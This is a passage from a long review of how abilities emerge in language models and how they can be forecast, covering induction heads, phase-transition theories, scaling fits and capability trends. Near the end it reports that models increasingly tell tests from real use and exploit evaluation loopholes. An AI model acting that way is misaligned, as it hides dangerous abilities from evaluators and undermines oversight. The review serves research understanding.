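For the smaller model with 10% exam questions, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the losses form a single cluster (p < 0.001). With 5%, the weak runs formed clusters in loss that were not visible in accuracy. The loss on the training text formed one smooth cluster, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain the split.

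The MMLU experiment mainly measures whether a run learned the answer format. Random guessing gets 25% of the questions right, so a run that scored near 0% was failing to name a valid option, and many of the "successful" runs had learned little more than how to guess. The runs also shared most of their pretrained weights. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the general result with ten fully pretrained Pythia models of each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

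In another experiment, networks learned to turn English statements into questions, and larger networks varied more between runs. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one that moved the first auxiliary verb. Three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

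Zhao and colleagues show that, contrary to Schaeffer and colleagues, a continuous metric does not always smooth out a jump, since individual runs can differ sharply in what they have learned. They also challenge the view that an ability switches on at a particular size, by showing that networks of the same size can succeed or fail. There is still a minimum size. In the addition experiment, successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, but larger networks were needed for most runs to succeed. A study with one run per size would probably have placed the minimum too high.

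The chance that a training run succeeds can also fall as networks grow. Zhao and colleagues trained networks of different widths on a counting task, using 250 random seeds for each width. As the networks got wider, average accuracy first fell and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving throughout, so the average fell because fewer runs succeeded.

### What a sound measurement needs

Showing that an ability appears at a certain size requires training several models with different random seeds, both at that size and at the sizes around it. If half of all runs succeed, the success rate measured from 10 runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for 200 runs. Developers can't repeat their largest training runs this often, and a single result can't show how likely a run of that size is to succeed.

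An evaluation also needs more than one metric. Exact match measures whether the answer is usable, while a continuous score can show earlier progress if it is compared with a baseline for guessing. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends varying the prompts, removing the solved examples and separating questions by difficulty. The number of samples needed depends on the lowest success rate that matters. If that rate is p, it takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and many more to estimate the rate accurately.

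The choice of horizontal axis can change the apparent shape of the same data. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, for example, rose by 7 points between 6 and 13 billion parameters and by 72 points between 13 and 175 billion. It gained about 6 points per doubling of size over the first interval and about 19 over the second, so the improvement accelerates on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis the improvement slows down, because the gain per billion parameters fell from 1 point to 0.44.

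## Mechanisms that produce a sudden gain in ability

Some jumps remain after researchers change the metric and collect more samples, so something in the network must have changed. In a few cases researchers have identified the change by altering attention heads in real language models and seeing an ability disappear or appear earlier. The clear evidence for other explanations, including the best theory of why the change is abrupt, still comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

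### Two heads that continue a repeated string

Take the string "K 7 M 2 K". Since 7 followed K the first time, 7 is a good guess for the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers produce this guess:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The vector for 7 now contains a record that K came before it, the vector for M a record of 7, and so on.
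2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second K, with these records. The record stored at 7 matches, so most of the attention weight goes to 7.
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of 7.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training. They normally require two layers, because the match in step 2 depends on a record that an earlier layer writes.

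Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. They measured how much a model gained from its context by comparing its average loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed level. The final difference was similar in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed during the same period, which was only 1 or 2% of training for the large models.

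The change also made a small bump in the average loss curve, so it must have affected many tokens. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the model became better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" once the name had appeared several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A copying mechanism would produce both effects.

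One-layer models never showed the jump. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each head could match on a mixture of a token and the one before it, which makes step 1 unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models also showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit from context.

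They did not remove heads from their largest models, for which they had only about 15 checkpoints. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test on somewhat larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences from context. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. So there is good causal evidence that language models use induction heads to continue patterns. The evidence for the broader hypothesis, that these heads account for most learning from context in large models, is still mainly correlational.

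The window in which induction heads form does not seem to depend on special training text. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training. The heads continued to develop when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in a 100-step window during which the heads normally emerge. This suggests that ordinary data push the network steadily towards a threshold.

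### Moving attention patterns back in time

Baherwani and colleagues made an ability appear early in experiments on Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. They gave the models prompts that required them to complete a repeated string, finish a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or choose the right one of two names.

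Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present if the correct token was the model's most probable next token, and as emerging at the first training step where this was true. Because most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, they estimated that step as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before. Larger models acquired abilities earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds for models of the same size.

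The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so an all-or-nothing score did not create the jump. But 1,000 steps of Pythia training cover about 2.1 billion tokens, so the rise could look gradual with more frequent checkpoints.

They then compared the last checkpoint before emergence with the first one after it:

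1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern, meaning its attention weights.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but made one head use its later pattern. Everything else, including the information that the head moved, came from the earlier weights.
3. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the change raised the probability of the correct token.
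4. They replaced the patterns of the top 16 heads together.

Replacing all 16 attention patterns recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints, and replacing fewer recovered less. On the repeated string, two of the heads had changed from nearly even attention to the patterns of an induction circuit, in which one head attends to the previous token and the other to the token to copy. The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns.

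This is direct causal evidence from language models, but the models have fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks are elementary. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test, so part of the gain may be specific to that prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of top heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets.

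### Finding three bits out of sixteen

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task that has one. The network receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 output bits. Each output is the parity of three particular input bits: 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The first output might depend on bits 2, 9 and 14, and the network has to learn this from examples. A partly correct pattern does not reduce the loss, because if the network attends to only two of the three bits, the third still reverses the answer half the time.

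A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned a parity task in a series of sudden drops, as it found the right bits for one output after another. In one drop that Baherwani and colleagues examined, two heads changed together from nearly even attention to attending to the correct bits. When they raised the attention scores of the correct bits by hand, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. Most of the training time had therefore gone into finding the correct bits, since computing their parity was easy.

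The number of possible patterns helps to explain which versions of the task a network can learn:

| Input bits | Relevant bits per output | Possible choices of bits | Learned within 10,000 steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 560 | Yes |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | Almost no progress |
| 32 | 16 | About 600 million | No |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | Yes |

With 32 bits, the networks nearly always failed unless each output depended on just one bit or on all 32. Length also matters when the pattern is simple. In a second task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows lengthened the initial plateau, and with 512 cells no network made any progress in 10,000 steps. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads also emerge more slowly when the context is longer.

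Larger models may acquire abilities sooner because they have more heads. In both tasks, adding heads of a given size lowered the final loss. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for patterns independently. If each head had a 5% chance of finding the right pattern in a given period, the chance that at least one would find it would be 34% with 8 heads and 81% with 32.

This is still a hypothesis for language models, because larger Pythia models differ in more than their number of heads. In the artificial tasks, size did not always help. Networks with 8 or 12 layers failed at the parity task that a one-layer network could learn, and very small heads slowed learning in the row task. The plateau also depends on the architecture. An MLP-Mixer, which learns a fixed way of combining positions instead of using attention, learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer.

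### Why softmax attention can switch abruptly

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derived a theory of how the previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit, forms. They studied a one-layer, one-head network that receives a sequence of random tokens and has to output, at each position, the token before it.

The theory uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable attention pattern after training on P sequences. Two things make a pattern probable: it fits the data, and many settings of the weights produce it without needing large weights. If c is the strength of copying, the pattern to expect is the one that minimises, roughly,

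S(c) = cost(c) − P × benefit(c)

Here the cost is low for patterns that many small-weight settings produce, and the benefit measures how well the pattern fits the data.

The softmax function in standard attention makes each token's attention weights add up to 1. Before the head has learned anything, it attends equally to every token. A slight preference for the previous token carries a penalty larger than its benefit, but the benefit grows faster than the penalty as the preference strengthens. With enough data, S therefore has two minima, one near equal attention and one with strong copying, with a ridge between them. More data deepens the copying minimum. At about 300 sequences, it becomes the lower of the two, and the most probable pattern switches to copying in a strict first-order phase transition, without passing through the patterns in between.

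Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the attention weights need not add up to 1. They can all be zero, and they start there. According to the theory, zero becomes unstable at about 23 sequences, and equal attention to all tokens grows continuously from it. The single neuron's two stable states grew from zero in the same way when w passed 1. Physicists call this a second-order transition. Copying then gradually replaces equal attention over several hundred sequences, without another transition.

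Lavie and colleagues trained networks with different sequence lengths and vocabularies, and the changes occurred close to the theoretical predictions. For linear attention, they reported only the runs that reached the best minimum. For softmax attention, the amount of data required grows roughly as L ln² L, where L is the sequence length, so going from 25 to 50 tokens would nearly triple it. These tests are much stronger evidence for a phase transition than a single steep learning curve would be.

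However, the model is very simple. It has no second layer to complete the induction circuit, its tokens are random, and it is trained directly on copying instead of next-token prediction. The calculation also assumes an extremely wide network. The jump appears when comparing networks trained on different amounts of data, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw theirs during single training runs. The theory gives a plausible reason for their jump, but nobody has derived such a jump for a language model.

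### How many jumps make a smooth curve

If models learn in jumps, their average loss might be expected to fall in visible steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that it looks smooth because it averages over a huge number of small jumps. Their model makes three main assumptions:

- Knowledge and skills come in separate units, called quanta, and a network has either learned a unit or not.
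- Networks learn the most useful units first, so a larger network gets further down the same list.
- The k-th skill on the list is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(a+1)), where a is a positive constant.

The simplest version also assumes that each prediction needs at most one skill, and that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. After a network has learned the first n skills, the loss that remains above the floor is proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

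Σ k^(−(a+1)) over k > n ≈ ∫ k^(−(a+1)) dk from n to ∞ = n^(−a)/a

With a = 1, this sum is about 0.095 after 10 skills, 0.010 after 100 and 0.001 after 1,000. The n-th skill removes roughly a fraction a/n of the remaining loss, so the thousandth removes only 0.1%. But the loss falls all at once on the few predictions that need that skill. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the formula becomes the scaling law A N^(−a).

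Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 parity tasks, each depending on its own three bits out of 100. They set the task frequencies to follow the assumed law with a = 0.4. Small networks learned individual tasks suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell approximately as a power law. The mechanism therefore works when the data have this structure.

It is much less certain that language has this structure. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell gradually across several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens that improved gradually depend on many skills. This is possible, but enough hidden skills could explain almost any gradual curve, so such curves hardly test the theory.

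They also looked for individual skills by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouping those that would change its weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If each group is a skill, the Pythia scaling exponent of 0.083 implies that group size should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory. But the measurement is also compatible with −1.35, the value implied by the scaling exponent of 0.35 that Barkeshli and colleagues got from the Chinchilla data, so the test can't distinguish between two scaling exponents that differ by a factor of four.

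Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns is discrete. Their model also assumes that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, but according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model usually underestimates how steeply the loss falls with training steps. That paper offers an alternative, the Domino model, in which the time needed to learn n skills is proportional to n.

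### Abilities that need several parts

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but many abilities build on others. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained networks on 32 tasks that each combined two parities, one private to the task and one shared by all of them. The correct answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and otherwise 1. The best possible results at each stage are:

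| What the network has learned | Loss in bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither parity | 0.81 | 75% |
| The private parity only | 0.50 | 75% |
| Both parities | 0 | 100% |

A network that knows neither parity does best by always answering 1. Once it learns the private parity, it can be certain of the answer when that parity is 0 but must still guess when it is 1, so its loss falls while its accuracy stays the same. On one task that Minniti and colleagues studied, the loss levelled off near 0.5, then dropped sharply when the network learned the shared parity. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have seen no improvement until then. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which a model gradually learns internal features before it suddenly masters the whole task.

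An ability that requires all of its parts can't appear until the network has learned the slowest one. But a network may not need the parts that a person would use. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues varied how often a combined task appeared relative to the simpler task it was built from. When the two were about equally common, the networks learned the simpler task first. When the combined task was five times as common, they learned most of the combined tasks first, apparently by a more direct route. None of these experiments used natural language or a large language model.

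Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for the same ordering in language models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They used 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. For example, one simple task turns "run" into "running", another puts a word in capitals, and their combination turns "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, on each task. The models reached that level on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even though they had trained on different data. The similarity was much weaker when the researchers defined the threshold relative to each model's best score.

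In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one part, and in 3 it emerged before both. The 54 include ties, and because each model had only about 20 checkpoints, the combined task may have emerged before a part in some of those ties. A combined task could also emerge later because it is harder. To show that a missing part delayed it, researchers would have to supply or withhold that part during training and see whether the combined ability emerged earlier or later.

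## Forecasting an ability before it appears

Researchers found most of these mechanisms by studying jumps that had already happened. A developer planning a large training run might want to forecast the finished model's loss, its score on a particular benchmark, or the training step at which an ability will appear. Scaling laws predict the loss quite well, but an accurate loss forecast is not enough to predict the other two.

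### Why a loss forecast is not enough

A scaling law forecasts L, the average loss over all the text, but a benchmark score depends on the model's loss on the correct answers. Du and colleagues found that the loss differs between documents, so the loss on the answers may not fall at the same rate as L. If the training text contains nothing like a benchmark question, the loss on its answer depends on how well the model generalises, which may depend on more than L.

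A forecaster can try to learn the relation between L and the score from small models, but this fails if those models all have the same score. In Du and colleagues' experiments, exam scores stayed near 25% until L fell to about 2.2. A forecaster who had only models with a higher loss could predict the next model's loss perfectly and still have no reason to expect a score other than 25%.

A scaling law gives the same prediction for every random seed, so it can't predict differences between seeds in when an ability appears during training. Zhao and colleagues found that runs of the same size can split into successes and failures. They conclude that a forecast needs to include both the probability that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

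### Two-step fits from loss to accuracy

The usual method forecasts the loss from the amount of computation, then converts the loss into a score. In the best case, the second step follows a simple formula such as

y = a exp(c x) + b

where y is the score, x measures the loss on text held back from training, and a, b and c are fitted constants.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks to check how often such forecasts work. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. A different formula might fit some of the steep rises, so more than 39% of the tasks might be forecastable, but a formula with a bend is hard to fit before the bend has appeared.

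The choice of text for measuring the loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, both groups followed the same curve of score against loss when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on program code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better. On another test, CoQA, switching from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better.

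Small differences between experiments can have a similar effect. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, one study showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more encouraging result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss tracks ability across changes in model size and architecture as long as the pretraining data stay the same. This fits the reversals on CoQA, which came from comparing models trained on different data. However, Lourie and colleagues found irregular curves on most tasks even with the training and validation text held constant. Researchers have also tried more flexible formulas and task-specific losses, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026)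 still describes predicting scores reliably as a challenge.

### Making the task easier for small models

If every available model scores at chance, a forecaster can give the models some help, measure how much they need, and work back to the case without help. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did this with finetuning, which here means further training on examples of the task itself. Finetuned models rise above chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, and more finetuning examples move this point further. The method has four steps:

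1. Take checkpoints of a small model with different pretraining losses L, and finetune each one on different numbers of examples D.
2. Describe the scores by a line that is flat while L is above some value E and rises once L is below it: score = B + A max(E − L, 0).
3. Fit the way that E moves with the number of examples, using E(D) = k (log D)^α + C.
4. Set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the forecast for models without finetuning.

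Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast of E was within 0.1 nats of the true value (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). They then removed the best checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On the MMLU exams, it could forecast the rise with 4.3 times less computation than the first successful model used. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2.3 and 1.9 on the other two benchmarks.

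An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also tested Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which solved almost none of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark. They forecast that scores would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this forecast, because Meta had not trained a larger LLaMA 2. The method was designed to forecast where scores start to rise, not how high they will go.

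van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give the models hints instead of extra training. A model might see the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of its words masked. In a third version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. The hint level H is zero on the original test and rises as the model gets more help. The forecast comes from an S-shaped curve in

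β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of the training computation (or of the number of parameters) and the βs are fitted constants. The curve can also have a floor and a ceiling. Because C and H enter as a sum, a given amount of hint is worth a fixed multiple of computation. Suppose that raising H by 0.25 helps as much as ten times the computation. A small model that reaches 20% with H = 0.75 then implies that a model with 1,000 times the computation would reach 20% with no hint.

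The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained on one data recipe with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. The version with the stronger model used only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, and it forecast the largest model's GSM8K score, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The worst ordinary forecast was nearly 100% on a mathematics competition for a model that scored 12%, because two small models with scores near zero hardly constrain the curve.

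These figures probably exaggerate the advantage over ordinary methods. The main comparison left out cases where every model scored above zero, which are the easiest for an ordinary fit. The ordinary fit also went straight from computation to score, so the comparison does not show how well a two-step fit, from computation to loss and then from loss to score, would have done. On Delphi, masked solutions and partial solutions gave large errors in opposite directions, and their average did well partly because the errors cancelled. But the result supports the idea that weak models contain usable information about a test they all fail.

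Random seeds mattered here too. With only the original runs, mostly one per scale, the average error on Delphi was 10.2 points. It fell to 3.3 when van Adrichem and colleagues trained more seeds at the smaller scales and averaged the results.

### Fits across many public models

A developer can also skip the small training runs and forecast from the scores of other people's models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for about 7,000 public models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below, given the computation used for pretraining. The curve estimates the score good developers can reach with that computation after finetuning and other later training. For 10²⁴ pretraining operations, the curves gave 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems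 and 83% on a test of following instructions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a curve stays valid by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. Most periods lasted three months. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This measure mainly detects curves that are too low, because a curve that is far too high has 100% of models below it, which is only 2 points off. They also used a second measure that penalises high curves, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks. In hard mathematics, new models beat the old curve more often than the intended 2%, so the best attainable score was rising even at a fixed amount of computation.

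The tests covered only amounts of computation present in both periods, so they show that a curve can remain valid for a few months but not that it can be extended to a larger model.

| Method | What the test forecast | Distance covered by the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step fit, as checked by Lourie and colleagues | Nothing new; they checked the shape of existing curves | None | 18 of 46 tasks regular |
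| Finetuning, Snell and colleagues | The loss at which scores start to rise | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | Within 0.1 nats on four benchmarks |
| Hints, van Adrichem and colleagues | The GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model | 1,000 times the computation | Within 3 percentage points |
| Public models, Zhang and colleagues | The range of scores in the next period | About three months, with no increase in computation | Stable on four of six benchmarks |

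In all these tests, the models that would confirm or refute the forecast already existed. Snell and colleagues note that they forecast only modestly ahead in computation, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's scores from models trained with one-thousandth of the computation. But OpenAI's forecasts were for tasks on which smaller models were already improving.

### Forecasting when an ability will arrive

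*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is about forecasting an ability within a single training run. Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers, which differed only in their seed, on an artificial language in which sequences often repeated. The ability was continuing a repeated sequence, which depends on induction heads. Howe counted it as present once its measured benefit reached 2 nats in two tests in a row, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

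The warning signal was the score of the previous-token head, the earlier attention head that induction heads rely on. An alarm went off when this score passed a fixed threshold. The runs acquired the ability in almost the same order as their alarms went off, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean exactly the same order). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the time the ability took to appear.

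A rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation. But even with a threshold that Howe had chosen with hindsight, its median lead was 50 steps, and in at least one run its alarm came after the ability appeared. The loss rule was detecting the jump as it happened, so a correlation is weak evidence that a signal gives early warning unless its lead is also reported.

Before training began, earlier runs could be used to predict when the ability would appear to within a range of 1,750 steps. The alarm narrowed this to 300 steps. Howe set the interval using half of the runs, and it was correct for all 15 others. Without changing the settings, it was also correct for 10 of 10 new runs of a wider network and 9 of 10 runs on a different language.

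A warning signal also needs testing on runs where the ability never appears. Howe made such runs by removing all repetition from the training text, or by using only one layer, which can't form the usual induction circuit, and found no false alarms. But in the original language, a previous-token head is useful only for copying, so without repetition, developing one would not have improved the network's predictions.

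Howe then designed a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. Networks developed the head for this purpose, and the simple rule raised false alarms in all 10 runs in which copying could not develop. A stricter rule required the head and an early, partial improvement in copying at the same time. It raised no false alarms, put ten successful runs in the right order, and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. So the presence of one component is not enough to forecast an ability if the network can use that component for something else.

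The fixed lead did not hold when the training settings changed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. In a retrospective analysis of 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the ability, which suggests multiplying the alarm time by 1.19. With its range fixed beforehand at 1.11 to 1.36, this proportional rule correctly predicted all five runs at a new learning rate. It applies to more settings than the fixed rule but is less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed rule predicts that the ability will appear between steps 6,325 and 6,625, while the proportional rule predicts between about 6,100 and 7,500.

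Howe also tested warning signals on 466 grokking runs. The overall size of the weights gave useful warnings in ordinary runs but none when an intervention held that size constant. A combination of signals gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning with few false alarms, but it failed under the same intervention. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but a fresh test showed that it had mostly been detecting the intervention itself.

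Howe does not claim that the method is ready for large models. The main experiments cover one ability, small networks and artificial languages, and nobody has explained why the alarm comes 84% of the way to the ability. Most abilities that developers worry about have no known precursor. A company also trains its largest model only once, without comparison runs in which the ability is blocked, so it could not measure the rate of false alarms. Howe argues that developers could in principle do such runs at any scale.

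### Why the Pythia models seem to agree on the timing

Howe's seeds differed in timing, but five public Pythia series with 70 to 410 million parameters all seemed to acquire copying at the same point, about 2.1 billion tokens into training. Howe points out that these series share a batch size and context length. Aoyama and Wilcox, whose formula Howe uses for comparison, use these two settings and the statistics of neighbouring tokens to predict when induction heads form. Their formula gives one time for each configuration, so it can explain the typical time but not the differences between seeds.

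The spacing of the checkpoints probably hides those differences. Copying was absent at about step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and strong at about step 1,000 (2.1 billion). The slowest of Howe's 30 seeds took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. If the Pythia runs varied by the same factor, for example from step 600 to step 786, they would all first show the ability at the step 1,000 checkpoint. PolyPythias has ten seeds per size, but most of its checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, too far to measure a difference this small.

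The public checkpoints support the order of events. In Pythia, the previous-token head had clearly formed at 1.07 billion tokens, before copying appeared. Howe found the same order in two generations of the OLMo models, which differ from Pythia in architecture and data. In the second generation, the head was present at 1 billion tokens, and copying had appeared by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion. Copying can also weaken later in training. In the smallest Pythia model, the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

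### Smooth trends and the next ability

Forecasts of overall AI progress often use an average over many tasks. One such measure, from the evaluation group METR, is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

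The two growth rates diverge quickly. At the older rate, a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. Public models had reached up to 27 hours by then, but METR measured this on new and harder tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Over the following year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 3 at the older rate and about 10 at the newer one.

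The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, also rose faster than expected. According to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a score of 161, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. At 14 points a year, the company's best score would have been about 166 in November, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

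The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes a METR investigation that found a similar change inside Anthropic. On the company's own version of the index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and ruled out faster growth in training computation as an explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

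So a smooth trend can change slope, and it may not apply to every kind of work. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers, and warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on internal use that extrapolated time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can complete.

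Even a correct forecast of an average score does not show which ability will appear next. A model could gain five points on a combined index by improving a little on every benchmark or a great deal on a few. Snell and colleagues have to choose a task before finetuning on it, van Adrichem and colleagues need worked solutions, and Howe needs a known precursor. None of these methods would find an ability that nobody had thought to test.

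The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), written with advice from more than 100 experts, is also cautious about the overall trend, calling the future pace of improvement "hard to predict". According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. METR's findings from November are evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research in at least one company.

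Bengio and colleagues also describe abilities as "jagged", because leading models do well on some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simpler. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Scores that are too low would also distort forecasts, because a curve fitted to them will predict that the ability appears at a larger scale than it actually does.

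## What the training objective predicts about a network

The forecasts in the previous section all began with measurements of trained models. Developers don't have to measure the training objective, because they choose it before training. Pretraining adjusts a language model to predict the next token, and some of the model's behaviour and even some of its internal structure follow from that objective.

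### What a perfect predictor would do

Take one context. Let p(y) be the probability that token y really comes next in the source of the training text, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss on the next token is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

where the sums run over all tokens. The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q(y) = p(y) for every token. Training can therefore lower the expected loss only by reducing this divergence.

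Suppose the next token can be either of two, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.61, and one that gives each token 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. A model that puts 0.99 on the more common token has a loss of 1.39, because it gives the other token a probability of only 0.01 and that token appears 30% of the time. The best predictor therefore matches the probabilities in the data, including the rate of errors. If people get sums wrong 5% of the time in a certain kind of text, the best predictor also gets them wrong 5% of the time in that kind of text.

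The full objective averages the loss over contexts, weighted by how often each one occurs. A model with zero divergence in every context would generate whole texts with the same probabilities as the source. (This holds for the expected loss on fresh text. A model that perfectly minimised the loss on a finite collection could simply recite it.)

The training objective gives no weight to contexts that never occur, so it does not constrain the model's behaviour on them, and it gives very little weight to rare contexts. If the average divergence is D, the divergence on a fraction f of the contexts can be as large as D/f. With D = 0.01 nats and f = 0.001, that is 10 nats, enough for the model to give a probability of only 1 in 22,000 to a token that is certain to come next.

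### Tracking what produced the text

Predicting well can require more than matching surface patterns. For example, a source might have two hidden states, A and B. In state A, it writes x 80% of the time and y 20% of the time. In state B, these probabilities are reversed. After each symbol, the source switches states with probability 0.1. A reader sees only the symbols.

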